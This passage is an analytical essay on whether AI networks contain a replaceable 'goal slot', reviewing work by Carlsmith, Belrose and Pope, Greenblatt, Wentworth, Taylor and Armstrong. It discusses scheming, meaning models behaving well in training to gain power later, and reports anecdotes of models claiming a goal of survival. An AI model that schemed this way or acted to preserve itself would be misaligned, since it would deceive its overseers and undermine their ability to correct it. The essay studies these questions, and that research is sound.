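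Hubinger and colleagues gave another reason in 2019 why training might produce a network that searches, which is that a search procedure can be a short description of a complicated policy. Listing every turn in a long maze takes more information than describing a general method for finding paths. Training methods that favour simple networks might therefore produce the general method even if they used only one maze. A penalty on running time would instead favour answers worked out in advance, and gradient descent might never reach a search procedure if a partial one is useless. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to the field, still teaches the basic argument and applies it to any flexible model trained by gradient descent, including models that predict the next word. The 2019 argument was theoretical and came without examples, but researchers have since studied a network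 that learned to plan its moves in the puzzle game Sokoban.

These arguments are stronger evidence for search than for an exchangeable goal. Chess positions vary enormously, but the goal is always to win. A network trained on chess could search in every position and still propose moves, discard moves and judge positions in ways useful only for winning.

### Clean and messy goal-directedness

In *"Clean" vs. "messy" goal-directedness* (2023), Carlsmith describes an agent as cleanly goal-directed if its cognition divides into a goal slot and a goal-pursuing engine, which includes its world model, its reasoning about means and ends, and its other skills. In a messily goal-directed agent, goal pursuit emerges from a tangle of heuristics, impulses and desires that particular circumstances trigger, and it is hard to say which are goals and which are beliefs or skills. Carlsmith regards this as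 a spectrum with humans somewhere in the middle, and admits to not being fully clear about the distinction.

One reason to expect a clean design is that people can reason about how to do almost any task described to them, and often do a decent job at the first attempt. Carlsmith infers that they have some kind of reusable reasoning ability, and expects AI systems that match humans on varied tasks to have one too. But people also reach for a biscuit without having decided to, trade bonds by instinct, and tell the truth without calculating whether honesty serves their final goals. These local habits are fast and often better than explicit reasoning in familiar conditions. A bond trader with the right instincts may beat one who thinks through every trade, but then do badly when trading cryptocurrency. Since every real mind has limited resources and experience, Carlsmith expects even somewhat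 superhuman AI to remain messy to some extent.

Carlsmith uses two applicants for a job on a factory farm to illustrate how values and skills can mix. Bob is a compassionate animal-rights advocate who wants the wages to donate to animal charities. Fred doesn't care about animals or money, but loves doing the farm's tasks as efficiently as possible. They are equally intelligent and fit. Carlsmith expects Fred to do the job better, because Bob would push animals into cages more gently and be distracted by horror and disgust.

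Bob has at least two motives, a plan to raise money for animals and a direct aversion to hurting them. The aversion interferes with the plan, so the example doesn't quite show one goal using the same machinery as a skill. Someone who had only the plan might work as well as Fred, and Carlsmith acknowledges that spies and people who earn money to give away often perform well at jobs they do for other reasons. The example does show that a value can influence attention and movement without acting through an explicit plan, so an engineer who rewrote the objective of Bob's plan would not change his compassion.

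If trained networks are like this, gradient descent would have to change many of a network's habits and patterns of attention together to redirect its skills. A small adjustment to its goal would not be enough. Carlsmith draws this conclusion specifically about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training in order to gain power later. A chat model may earn much of its reward through local habits of helpfulness. To turn it into a schemer, training would have to make those habits depend on a calculation about what serves some other goal.

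### The hospital planner

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) go further than Carlsmith. They define goal realism as the view that an AI's goals are the fundamental explanation of its behaviour. They defend goal reductionism, the view that an AI just learns a collection of heuristics for different contexts, and that people describe it as having goals to categorise patterns in its behaviour. They use Millidge's argument about the drawbacks of flexibility to predict that trained networks will not have goal slots. They also argue that a network with an explicit internal objective would not fit goal realism.

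Belrose and Pope imagine a system for planning hospital operations. A language model proposes *N* plans. A classifier, trained on past plans, estimates the chance that each one will lead to a malpractice lawsuit, and the system adopts the plan with the lowest estimate. The system meets Hubinger and colleagues' definition of an optimiser, with the classifier's score as its internal objective. Belrose and Pope argue that "minimise the odds of a lawsuit" still may not be a good description of what the system does.

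When *N* is small, the chosen plan depends mostly on the language model. A hundred samples will all be fairly ordinary plans, and the classifier will pick a cautious one. If some bizarre plan scores extremely well but the language model proposes it only once in a billion attempts, it has about a one in ten million chance of being among the hundred. Belrose and Pope therefore compare the language model to a prior probability and the classifier to evidence that shifts it, and the behaviour depends on both.

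Belrose and Pope argue that as *N* grows, the system would find adversarial examples, which are inputs that get extreme scores by exploiting a classifier's mistakes. For example, it might tell the staff to clean the operating room constantly and never perform the surgery. They do not expect it to propose blackmailing the hospital's managers into cancelling all operations, or hacking the server to change the scores. The classifier learned which features distinguished safe plans from risky ones in the records, so replacing a plan's passages about blackmail with more passages about cleaning and checking would improve its score. In a footnote they concede that a real learned search would not look like one round of random sampling, but they think any search that uses an internal score would behave similarly.

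The blackmail and hacking examples are stronger than the cleaning example, because a system that really did want to avoid lawsuits over surgery might also stop performing surgery. Blackmail would prevent lawsuits, and hacking would change the scores, only through effects on the world, but the classifier scores a plan's wording without predicting its effects.

But with a very large *N*, the system does reliably maximise the classifier's score. If an engineer substituted a classifier that estimated cost, the same language model would go on proposing plans and the system would choose ones that looked cheap. So the hospital planner has a part that someone could replace to change which of the language model's proposals it chooses. Belrose and Pope have a good argument against using a label for a system's internal objective to predict how it will behave in strange situations. They do not show that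 the objective makes no difference, or that nobody could replace it.

### Greenblatt's agent with a linear goal probe

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt replied to Belrose and Pope with a different design, which he described as somewhat artificial. It also draws *N* samples and picks the best, but it scores predicted results instead of the text of a plan. One component, *A*, proposes actions. A world model, *P*, takes the current input *s*, a proposed action *a* and the agent's goal, and produces a long list of numbers that represent predictions about what would happen. The goal is another list of numbers, *w*, that gives a weight to each prediction. The agent takes the action with the highest value of

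*w* · *P*(*s*, *a*, *w*).

Greenblatt calls *w* a linear probe because it has the same form as the probes researchers use to read information from activations, but here the agent itself uses the probe to make decisions.

Suppose this agent had the hospital's job and predicted only the number of operations and the number of lawsuits for each plan. The table shows invented predictions for three plans and the scores that three probes would give them.

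| Plan | Operations | Lawsuits | *w* = (0, −1) | *w* = (1, −10) | *w* = (1, −40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operate as usual | 100 | 2 | −2 | 80 | 20 |
| Accept only simple cases | 40 | 0.2 | −0.2 | 38 | 32 |
| Clean the room and never operate | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The agent operates as usual if each lawsuit counts as much as 10 operations, accepts only simple cases if each counts as much as 40, and never operates if only lawsuits count. The proposals and predictions are the same in every column. Changing *w* makes the agent pursue a new goal by suitable means and leaves its knowledge intact, so *w* is a goal slot in the full sense and would pass all three tests.

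The formula resembles the one for successor features. Those stored values became inaccurate when the goal changed because they were calculated for an agent that kept following its old policy. Greenblatt's world model receives *w* as an input, so it can predict what an agent with the new goal would do next. This avoids the problem only if the world model predicts accurately for goals the agent has never had.

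Greenblatt's other assumptions are just as demanding. Greenblatt supposes that the world model already includes every prediction that matters for doing well in training, that it represents long-run outcomes consistently, and that training adjusts only the probe. Because the distribution of proposed actions stays fixed, *A* might hardly ever propose the actions that a new goal needs. Greenblatt addresses this by making *N* very large, such as 2^64, or about 18 billion billion. Even if *A* proposed the right action only once in a million billion attempts, the agent would still consider it about 18,000 times, whereas with a million samples it would almost certainly never consider it.

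A search that large would also find the world model's mistakes. If *P* made a wildly optimistic prediction for one action in a trillion, 2^64 samples would contain about 18 million such actions, and the agent would tend to choose one of them. Belrose and Pope raised the same problem for the lawsuit classifier, and Greenblatt's design avoids it only by assuming a world model accurate enough for a search of this size. The probe is a real goal slot because Greenblatt specified a system in which everything else is general-purpose and accurate. He did not argue that training will produce such a system. He was sympathetic to a version of Belrose and Pope's view for the first AI systems capable of transforming the world, and thought those systems might not have hidden internal goals of the traditional kind.

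### Whether behaviour comes first

Belrose and Pope support reductionism by observing that an agent's goal cannot change without a change in its behaviour in some possible situation, which they take as a sign that behaviour is more basic than the goal. A thermostat is a counterexample. Changing the temperature setting of a working thermostat always changes when it would turn on the heating, but the setting still causes the heating to come on. A person can turn the dial in July and predict what will happen in December. The same is true of the probe in Greenblatt's agent, which an engineer could rewrite before the agent had done anything new.

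When a system has only stored responses, a description of its goal just summarises its behaviour. The policy that always goes left to the cheese contains nothing that corresponds to the thermostat's dial, so "it wants cheese" only describes what it does. Reductionism is therefore true of some systems and false of others, and finding out which kind a particular network is requires examining it. Greenblatt similarly argues that "goal slot" may be a poor description of anything in the human brain, but that there is pretty clearly something in a brain that could be changed to make a person coherently pursue different goals.

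Belrose and Pope also argue that goals have no precise content for a realist to discover. They cite the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who asked whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. In the frog's natural environment, the two aims have nearly the same results, so natural selection could not have favoured one over the other. Belrose and Pope follow the philosopher Alex Rosenberg in concluding that there is no fact about which one the frog is aiming at. That may be right about the frog, but a component can be replaceable even if no ordinary word describes its content exactly. For example, the probe (1, −40) is a definite list of numbers, whether or not "cautious" is a good name for it.

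Reductionism is attractive in practice because it turns questions about an AI's goals into questions about its training data. If people in the data pursue some goal and the model imitates the data well, its behaviour will look like pursuit of that goal. Belrose and Pope acknowledge that this does not settle which of several conflicting patterns will prevail in unfamiliar situations. In the maze with red doors, for example, the training data fit both "go to doors" and "go to red things", so predicting what the agent will do when the doors are blue requires knowing something about what it learned.

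Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, defend a position close to reductionism. They argue that measuring goal-directedness reveals only how well a formal model of an agent fits a system, not an objective property of it. They also argue that the same goal may be realised in many ways, even within one system, so a probe that recognises it in one form may miss it in another. They add that part of a goal may lie outside the agent. For example, a mouse might learn to search for something yellow, and so reliably find cheese, without representing cheese.

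To test whether a probe could recognise goals, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two artificial classification tasks. They then trained linear and nonlinear probes to identify a network's task from its raw weights. The probes did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goals are not directly encoded, but the experiment supports a much narrower conclusion. The networks sorted points into two groups and had no plans or outcomes to choose between. The probes also had to find an encoding shared by many separately trained networks. A researcher who wants to read or change one agent's goal needs only to find how that agent represents it, and would normally look at its activations as well as its weights.

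### Counting goals

Whether a network has a goal slot matters to one argument that training is likely to produce schemers. According to this argument, a model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward, whereas a schemer could have almost any long-term goal, since it would behave well in training as a means to that goal. There are more goals of the second sort, so training would probably produce one of them. Belrose and Pope object that similar reasoning would predict that neural networks memorise their training examples and fail on anything new, which generally doesn't happen.

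A defender could answer that one may count goals but not behaviours. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed spreading uncertainty evenly only over the variables that explain the others. If a network had a goal slot, the slot's contents would explain the network's behaviour, so Huemer's rule might allow counting goals. This is why Belrose and Pope attack goal realism. Belrose later explained on the Effective Altruism Forum that the attack was a fallback, unnecessary for anyone who already rejects spreading probability evenly over unknown possibilities.

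Some replies openly assume a separate slot for the goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI researcher, imagined a program containing the words "The goal is" followed by whatever bits were in the computer's memory. Many more random strings would specify some useless goal than helpfulness. Greenblatt applies the argument to his own design, whose world model would make many predictions about the distant future but would need only one that almost perfectly tracked reward. If the agent also understood its training and knew its own goal, a probe that valued nearly any long-run outcome would lead it to behave well and so protect that goal. A random probe that did well in training would then be more likely to value some long-run outcome than reward. Greenblatt calls the argument unclear, partly because he could only roughly guess how likely training was to select each kind of probe.

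If a network had a goal slot, people would know what to count when estimating which goals are likely, but they would still need to know how training fills the slot. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) compares the problem to Bertrand's paradox, which asks how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle drawn inside it. The answer is 1/3 if the chord is chosen by picking two random points on the circumference, 1/2 if by picking a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if by picking a random midpoint inside the circle. Counting goals likewise requires choosing a way to describe them and a way to sample the descriptions. One reader replied by imagining AIXI with a slot for its value function, filled by random strings, with shorter strings more likely. The author answered that there is probably no single correct way to encode value functions,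 and that AIXI is only one model of an intelligent network.

### Retargeting the search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, John Wentworth (2022) proposed using a goal slot to set a trained network's objective, if the network turned out to have one. Researchers would find the network's internal concept for what they wanted it to pursue, such as a user's intentions, then find its search process and direct it at that concept. Wentworth calls this "just retarget the search". It assumes that the network has a search process that can serve many different targets, and that its concepts correspond well enough to human ones. If both assumptions held, researchers could set the internal objective directly and wouldn't have to worry about whether training had produced the right one. They would still have to choose a good target, and Wentworth doesn't consider the method robust enough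 to try on a superintelligence.

In the discussion that followed, the AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that networks would contain such a search. He thought a model might consider ten plans, or even a million, but that most of the intelligence would then lie in generating those plans, so replacing the criterion for choosing among them might not solve the problem. Shah illustrated this with A*, a standard method for finding routes. At each step, A* explores the option with the lowest sum of distance already covered and estimated distance remaining. Changing the destination therefore requires changing the estimates too, and Shah expected a powerful system's estimates to be highly specific to its goal.

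Wentworth replied that a general search could produce its own estimates by relaxing the problem. In a maze, for example, it could ignore the walls and use the straight-line distance to the destination as an estimate of the distance remaining. This method works for any starting point and destination. A capable network could have general methods of this kind, along with knowledge about its environment that is useful for many goals.

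Another participant gave the example of Stockfish, a chess program that combines search with knowledge specialised for winning. If someone wanted it to have as many pawns as possible at some point in the game, its methods for judging whether a move helps to win and its tables of solved endgames would be of little use. Its search would still work with the new goal, but it would lose most of its skill. LeWAM's learned proposals have the same weakness.

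The better guide among these examples depends on how varied the goals were in training. A chess program always has the same goal, so it can specialise. A system that has to carry out thousands of different requests cannot store a separate set of tricks for each, so it benefits more from general methods. Wentworth pointed to a colleague whose job had included finding housing for 13 people at two days' notice, settling neighbours' complaints about a party, and shipping books abroad by Christmas. Someone who can do all that must have a reasoning ability that accepts new targets. This is Carlsmith's point about reusable reasoning, and it is the best argument that demand for general ability will produce something like a goal slot.

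However, these targets are tasks that people do for further reasons. Shah noted that some other part of the system must decide where to point the search, and asked whether Wentworth proposed to remove that part. Wentworth answered that a search often calls itself to solve smaller problems, and that researchers should retarget only the outermost call. Shah accepted that a trained network could have this structure, but still expected real systems to be more specialised and to search less. Shah also doubted that someone with complete knowledge of a human brain and the power to edit it could easily retarget a person. Wentworth expected that this would work, but that the result would be very unlike a normal human, because most people act mainly on stored habits and the altered person would single-mindedly pursue the target.

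If habits usually decide what a person's reasoning works on, that reasoning may have no top-level target, and an engineer would have to add one and override the habits. The person's skills might survive, but the engineer would have added a goal slot rather than found one. Wentworth suggests that a system without a retargetable search might not be very dangerous. Carlsmith's view is less reassuring, since humans are messy and can still seek power.

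### Models that reason about their own goals

Seth Herd makes a similar distinction for language models in *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* (2025). Developers train models to pursue many different goals that users supply, and Herd thinks this gives the models "something like a 'goal slot'". But the slot doesn't guarantee that humans will choose its contents, or that the model will interpret them as intended. The model's top-level goals, including whatever makes it follow users' instructions, are only implicit in its weights.

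Herd imagines a future model working through a long task. After each step, it identifies the larger aim that the step served and turns to that. Eventually it reaches the user's request, and might look for an aim behind that as well. It could conclude that its aim is to be helpful in the sense its developers meant, or that "helpfulness" really means following suggestions that appear in its input, which it can supply itself. Training on long tasks would discourage a model from abandoning a task halfway, but Herd points out that this pressure fades once the model stops abandoning tasks in training. The pressure may therefore be only just strong enough to prevent this in the conditions that training covered.

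In *Subjective functions*, the psychologist Samuel Gershman (2025) also doubts that everything an intelligent agent does serves one ultimate objective. Gershman considers the ability to invent new objectives an important feature of human-like intelligence, and proposes a framework in which an agent chooses its goals by a criterion that depends on its own internal state. Such an agent's current objective might be easy to replace, but the agent would soon choose another. Redirecting it permanently would require changing the criterion.

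Herd's scenario is speculative and relies on anecdotes, because Herd found no experiments that directly tested what happens when models reason at length about their goals. The anecdotes include reports that GPT-4o fairly often claimed to be conscious and to have the goal of survival, and a long conversation in which Claude Opus 4.1, with a lot of prompting from Herd, produced many of the same lines of reasoning. Herd also suggests that a model with a lasting memory might form explicit beliefs about its priorities and then try to keep them from changing, which would turn a messy agent into a cleaner one. If the model kept those beliefs as written notes, its developers could read and edit them, but the habits in its weights would still determine how far it acted on them.

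## Whether a goal can be told apart from beliefs and planning at all

Greenblatt's probe and Wentworth's retargetable search both treat an agent's goal as distinct from the knowledge and planning that serve it. In 2024 the AI researcher Jessica Taylor argued that minds do not generally divide that way. If she is right, a search for a separable goal component will usually fail because no part of the network is purely a goal.

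### The obliqueness thesis

Taylor's obliqueness thesis is that agents do not tend to divide into an orthogonal part, which is basically independent of intelligence, and a diagonal part, which converges to a single point as intelligence increases. Many of their components are oblique, meaning they change as the agent becomes more intelligent but never fully converge. This conflicts with the usual picture, in which values are orthogonal and beliefs are diagonal, so two superintelligences would agree about physics but might still value different things.

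Taylor thinks that something like a paperclip maximiser seems possible. Her main target is Yudkowsky's strong form, which says that a goal adds no difficulty beyond its own tractability. She reads it as a claim about the length of computer programs:

*K*(agent) ≈ *K*(intelligence) + *K*(goal) + constant,

where *K* is the length of the shortest program that specifies each thing. The sum fails if a goal can reuse machinery that the mind already has. Suppose that a planner takes 1,000,000 bits of code, including 10,000 bits for recognising human faces. As a separate program, the goal of making people smile would take 12,000 bits, because it would need to recognise faces too. Inside the planner it takes only 2,000, so the whole agent needs 1,002,000 bits instead of the 1,012,000 that the sum predicts. A goal about something for which the planner has no code, such as a rare type of crystal, would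 save nothing.

Reuse is a good reason to expect intelligence and goals to be correlated in practice, especially if training favours short programs, but it is a weaker objection to the strong form. Anyone with a general planner can write the goal as a separate program and join the two, so reuse makes the combined program shorter than the sum of its parts for some goals and longer for none. Reuse also doesn't make a goal hard to replace. The 2,000 bits that refer to the face code could refer to another concept instead, which is roughly what Wentworth proposed.

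Taylor's other arguments are about how values change as an agent gets smarter. An agent must express its values in terms of some theory of what exists, and a more intelligent agent will adopt a better theory. Human evolution produced concerns with food and social acceptance without any knowledge of physics, and Taylor isn't convinced that such concerns can be satisfactorily translated into physical terms. She also points out that exact probabilities and utilities require far too much computation in a complex environment. Limited agents have something rougher, which becomes more coherent as they become more capable, so the form of their values changes.

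Her model of this process is logical induction, an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and improves them as it reasons. Some of those statements can never be proved or disproved, but the algorithm still revises their probabilities to fit its other conclusions. If an agent used such statements to represent how good various outcomes were, its values would shift as it thought, and another agent's values might not end up in the same place.

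*Human decision processes are not well factored* (2023), an essay from the AI safety company Conjecture, similarly suggests that people's beliefs, values and ways of deciding are entangled from the start. People can separate them, but only with effort and only for the matter at hand. The essay's example is someone who proposes a new tool and resists a colleague's practical questions, partly because the idea is their own. The usual explanation is that people have separate beliefs and values, plus a bias that interferes with them. Conjecture objects that this explanation needs another correction for every bias psychologists discover. The example shows that a desire can distort a belief, but the two could still be distinct. The point about effort is more interesting because it suggests that an agent might acquire a separation it initially lacked.

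A network could still have a separable goal component even if its values drift as Taylor expects, because the three tests apply to a trained network at a single point in time. Its goal might change whenever it learned a new theory of physics, yet someone might still be able to replace that goal on any given day. Obliqueness is a stronger objection to the claim that a goal set early in training will stay the same as the system becomes more capable than it is to separability.

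### The duality of belief and value

Taylor also argues that an observer can move part of an agent's values into its beliefs without changing anything the agent does. Suppose that an agent assigns probability *P*(*s*) to each state of the world *s*, and that action *a* has utility *U*(*a*,*s*) in that state. It picks the action with the highest expected utility, Σ *P*(*s*)*U*(*a*,*s*). Now multiply each probability by any positive number *c*(*s*), and divide the utilities in that state by the same number. To make the new probabilities add up to 1, divide them all by their total, *Z*. The new expected utility is

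Σ [*P*(*s*)*c*(*s*)/*Z*] × [*U*(*a*,*s*)/*c*(*s*)] = (1/*Z*) Σ *P*(*s*)*U*(*a*,*s*).

The two *c*(*s*) terms cancel, and every action's score shrinks or grows by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

In the table, the first agent thinks rain and dry weather are equally likely. The second thinks rain is twice as likely as dry weather, but cares half as much about what happens when it rains.

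| | Rain | Dry | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| First agent: probability | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Takes an umbrella | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| Takes no umbrella | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second agent: probability | 0.67 | 0.33 | |
| Takes an umbrella | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Takes no umbrella | 0 | 10 | 3.33 |

Both agents take the umbrella, and new evidence doesn't make their choices differ. Suppose both hear a forecast that is twice as likely to be issued before dry weather as before rain. The first agent's probability of rain falls to one third, and its expected utilities become 5.33 with an umbrella and 6.67 without. The second agent's probability falls to one half, and its expected utilities become 4 and 5, so both agents now leave the umbrella at home.

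However, the second agent's utilities must depend on the state of the world as well as on the outcome. Suppose the first agent could also stay home with a cup of tea, which it values at 2 whatever the weather. For the second agent, the same tea has to be worth 1 when it rains and 2 when it doesn't. We can rule out most of these redescriptions by requiring a goal to assign each outcome the same value in every state.

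Taylor infers that values probably depend on intelligence, because beliefs do and beliefs and values are interchangeable in this way. She considers this weaker than her argument from limited computation, and it is weak because an agent can have separate beliefs and values even if its choices don't reveal them. Its choices depend only on the products of its probabilities and utilities, and a product doesn't determine its factors, just as a rectangle's area of 12 doesn't determine whether its sides are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. The agent could still store a definite probability of rain in one place and a definite dislike of getting wet in another.

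The network could also have neither and store only the products, which for the first agent are 4 and 2 with an umbrella and 0 and 5 without. Those four numbers are enough to make the choice, but none of them is a belief about rain or a value placed on staying dry. A network trained for one task has no obvious need to store the factors separately. If it stored only the products, changing its goal would mean recalculating all of them.

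### Many rewards for one pattern of behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that several reward functions often fit even infinite data equally well. Economists have the same problem when they infer preferences from choices. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, count the unknowns. With 10 states and 4 actions, a complete description of the agent's behaviour supplies 30 independent numbers, but by their count, its rewards, its beliefs about the results of actions and its discount factor together contain 431.

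This matters when the environment changes. In the earlier example of cheese and water, going left to the cheese is worth 0.9, and going right to it, through the junction, is worth 0.81. If the reward also includes a bonus of 1.8 for entering the junction and a penalty of 2 for leaving it, going right to the cheese is still worth 0.81, because 0.9 × 1.8 + 0.81 × (1 − 2) = 0.81, and the agent still goes left. But if someone changes the maze so that the episode ends at the junction, going right is worth 0.9 × 1.8 = 1.62, because the agent never incurs the penalty. The agent with the added terms then goes right to a dead end, while the original agent goes to the cheese.

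An observer could therefore tell these two agents apart by changing the maze. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching an agent in two sufficiently different environments can identify its rewards up to a constant. Assuming one unknown, such as the goal, also helps to identify another, such as the beliefs. They describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that a server wants only to win the game, and used the choice of serves to infer what the server believed about each serve's chances. But *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent's behaviour in new environments from behavioural data alone, even when a world model guides the agent.

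### Armstrong and Mindermann's result

These methods assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. It represents an agent as a planner *p* and a reward function *R*. The planner can be any rule, however irrational, that turns a reward function into a policy. A pair (*p*, *R*) fits the agent if *p*(*R*) is the agent's policy. The paper assumes that the observer knows this policy perfectly.

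Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and always produce the same policy. The agent in the table goes left to the cheese, and would take the cheese exit if it were at the junction. The table gives five pairs of planner and reward function that fit this behavior.

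| What the planner does | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Finds the highest total reward | 1 for reaching cheese |
| Finds the lowest total reward | −1 for reaching cheese |
| Ignores the reward and follows this policy | 0 for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for any action that this policy recommends |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for any action that this policy recommends |

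On the second line, the agent hates cheese but always picks the worst action for avoiding it. Watching it in more mazes may not rule this out, because such an agent would always behave like one that likes cheese and is good at getting it. A wrong guess could have serious consequences. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier result to show that, whatever an AI does on a person's behalf, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the person's behaviour.

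Most people would reject the last four pairs because they seem contrived. A natural way to make this precise is to apply Occam's razor and prefer simpler pairs, with simplicity measured by *K*. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work. A program for a pair needs very little additional code to produce the policy, because it only has to apply the planner to the reward. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy. The last three pairs in the table add only a few lines to the policy, so they are close to the minimum. The cheese-hating agent is about as simple as the cheese-loving one, since they differ only by two minus signs.

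Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the pair people would consider reasonable is more complicated than the contrived ones, because it has to identify which parts of a person's behaviour are mistakes. For instance, psychologists have found that thinking about the last digits of a social security number changes how much people will pay for goods. A reasonable pair would have to specify how strong this bias is and why it appears stronger for chocolate than for wine. They support the conjecture with qualitative arguments, including that philosophers and economists have failed to find a simple method of separating preferences from irrationality.

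This part of the case can be disputed. A person's behaviour is very complicated, and the shortest program for it might work by specifying the person's real preferences and real methods of planning. The contrived pairs would then be slightly longer, because each contains the whole policy. Armstrong has replied that a description of someone's biases is additional information, and that nobody has found a simple way to get it from the behaviour alone. The objection about minus signs is also weaker than it looks, because a simplicity prior normally halves a hypothesis's probability for each additional bit. If the double negation took 10 bits, the cheese-hating agent would be about a thousand times less likely. But the number of bits depends on the programming language, and it would be strange if the choice of language determined what an agent wanted.

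Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need "normative assumptions", assumptions about rewards or rationality that observation cannot supply. People must share many of these, because they often agree about what other people want. With suitable assumptions, inference from behaviour can work very well. *Behavioral Inference at Scale* (2025) reports inferring agents' motivations nearly perfectly in a navigation task, but identifying their belief systems less than half the time. Goals can therefore be inferred from behaviour despite the theorem, but anyone who infers one has relied on some view about how the agent plans.

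### Reading a task from raw weights

An experiment by Rajcic and Søgaard seems to suggest that looking inside an agent also fails to settle what its behaviour leaves open. They could not use probes to determine, from the raw weights of up to 1,000 small networks, which of two tasks each network had learned. Both tasks involved sorting points from two Gaussian (bell-shaped) clusters, but the clusters had different means and variances in each task. A straight boundary could separate the clusters in both tasks, so training was certain to succeed.

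Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the choice of probe might explain the result, but they prefer a deeper explanation. They argue that so many different arrangements of weights can implement the same goal that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable. But a very small network can illustrate a less dramatic consequence of this many-to-one relationship.

Suppose a network has one input *x* and two hidden units. The first unit multiplies *x* by 2 and the second multiplies it by 3. The output is 5 times the first unit's value, minus the second's, which is 10*x* − 3*x* = 7*x*. The network's weights are (2, 3, 5, −1). Swapping the two units gives (3, 2, −1, 5), which also computes 7*x*. So does (−2, −3, −5, 1), with every sign reversed, and so does (4, 3, 2.5, −1), with the first unit scaled up and its output scaled down. Ten hidden units would have 3,628,800 possible orders, before any change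 of sign or scale.

If training is as likely to produce a network as its sign-reversed copy, every weight averages zero across trained networks, whichever task they learned. A linear probe can only take a weighted sum of the weights, so it can learn almost nothing about the task from them. A nonlinear probe could in principle multiply the right pairs of weights and add the products, but it would have to discover this from at most 1,000 examples. Running the network on the input 1 would immediately give the answer, 7. If Rajcic and Søgaard's networks had hidden layers, these difficulties are enough to explain why the probes failed, so the failure doesn't imply that the networks contained no information about their tasks.

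Researchers who study networks' weights as data know this problem well. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* (2026) describes how a network's possible weight settings fall into classes whose members all produce the same function. *Universal Neural Functionals* (2024) reports that methods do significantly better at tasks that involve reading weights when they account for the fact that hidden units can be reordered without changing the function. *Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023) introduced such methods and used them to predict the accuracy of image classifiers from their weights. It also applied them to networks that each stored a single image or three-dimensional shape, aiming to classify what was stored. This comes much closer to identifying what a network has learned than Rajcic and Søgaard's result would suggest.

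Reading activations avoids much of the difficulty, because the researcher chooses an input and observes what the network does with it. *Finite Probes Suffice* (2026) studies when the activations from a set of inputs are enough to identify a network's function, and how to predict a network's properties from those activations.

### What internal structure can settle

In *Learning human preferences*, Armstrong distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about an agent. Black-box knowledge covers what the agent does in every situation. White-box knowledge also covers the algorithm that produces this behaviour. Structured white-box knowledge adds labels for which parts of the algorithm are beliefs, preferences or methods of choosing actions. He argues that simplicity is a good guide for inferring the algorithm from the behaviour, but a bad guide for inferring the labels from the algorithm. The simplest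 labelling might treat the belief and preference modules as parts that only pass information along, and label everything else the action selector, which is almost the same as the planner that ignores its reward.

Armstrong's solution is to assume more about what the labels mean, for example that preferences change more slowly than beliefs. One reader asked what would happen if no part of the algorithm corresponded to preferences, and they were only an onlooker's interpretation of it. Armstrong agreed that preferences are a way of interpreting an agent, but thought they might turn out to be a natural one. Another reader gave the example of hockey teams changing ends after the first period. A description that lists each team's target separately from its tactics needs to change only the targets when the teams switch. This suggests that when the same skills serve different targets, the simplest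 description will often separate the skills from the targets.

However, a researcher can test for a separable goal component without deciding what to call it. The five planner-reward pairs in the table fit the same behaviour, but as actual programs they would respond differently to an edit. Suppose someone replaces the reward with a reward of 1 for reaching water. The first program goes to the water. The second, which seeks the lowest reward, avoids it. The third still goes to the cheese. The other two consider only immediate rewards, so they have no preference at the start, but at the junction one takes the exit to the water and the other takes the exit to the cheese. Replacing the reward produces competent pursuit of water only in the first program.

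The same method distinguishes the two agents with umbrellas. If an engineer finds the stored probability of rain and sets it to 0.5, the first agent still takes an umbrella. The second agent now expects a utility of 4 with an umbrella and 5 without, so it leaves the umbrella behind. If the network stored only the products of probability and utility, the engineer would find no separate probability to change. Belrose and Pope's goal reductionism may be right about such a network.

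Researchers have begun to use evidence from inside real systems to separate beliefs from goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B a text map of a grid and asked it to move to a goal square, one step at a time. They then trained a probe to reconstruct the map from the model's activations before it started reasoning. A nonlinear probe identified around 70 per cent of the squares correctly, and its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were off by less than two squares on average. A linear probe was much less accurate.

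Arghal and colleagues checked whether each of the model's bad moves would have been good on the reconstructed map. On average, 57.9 per cent would have been. They infer that many of the model's failures came from a mistaken picture of the grid rather than from not pursuing the goal. Levine's pizza drone similarly delivers to a highway because its map is wrong.

The figure probably overstates how much the reconstructed map explains. An open grid often has two equally good moves out of four, so some mistakes would be optimal by chance even on a badly wrong map. Consistent with this, the share was 88.4 per cent in grids with few walls and 37.4 per cent in the most maze-like ones. Of all the model's moves, 82.5 per cent were optimal on the reconstructed map and about 87 per cent on the true one. Arghal and colleagues think the percentage is lower on the reconstructed map because they reduced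 a blurred representation to one square each for the agent and the goal.

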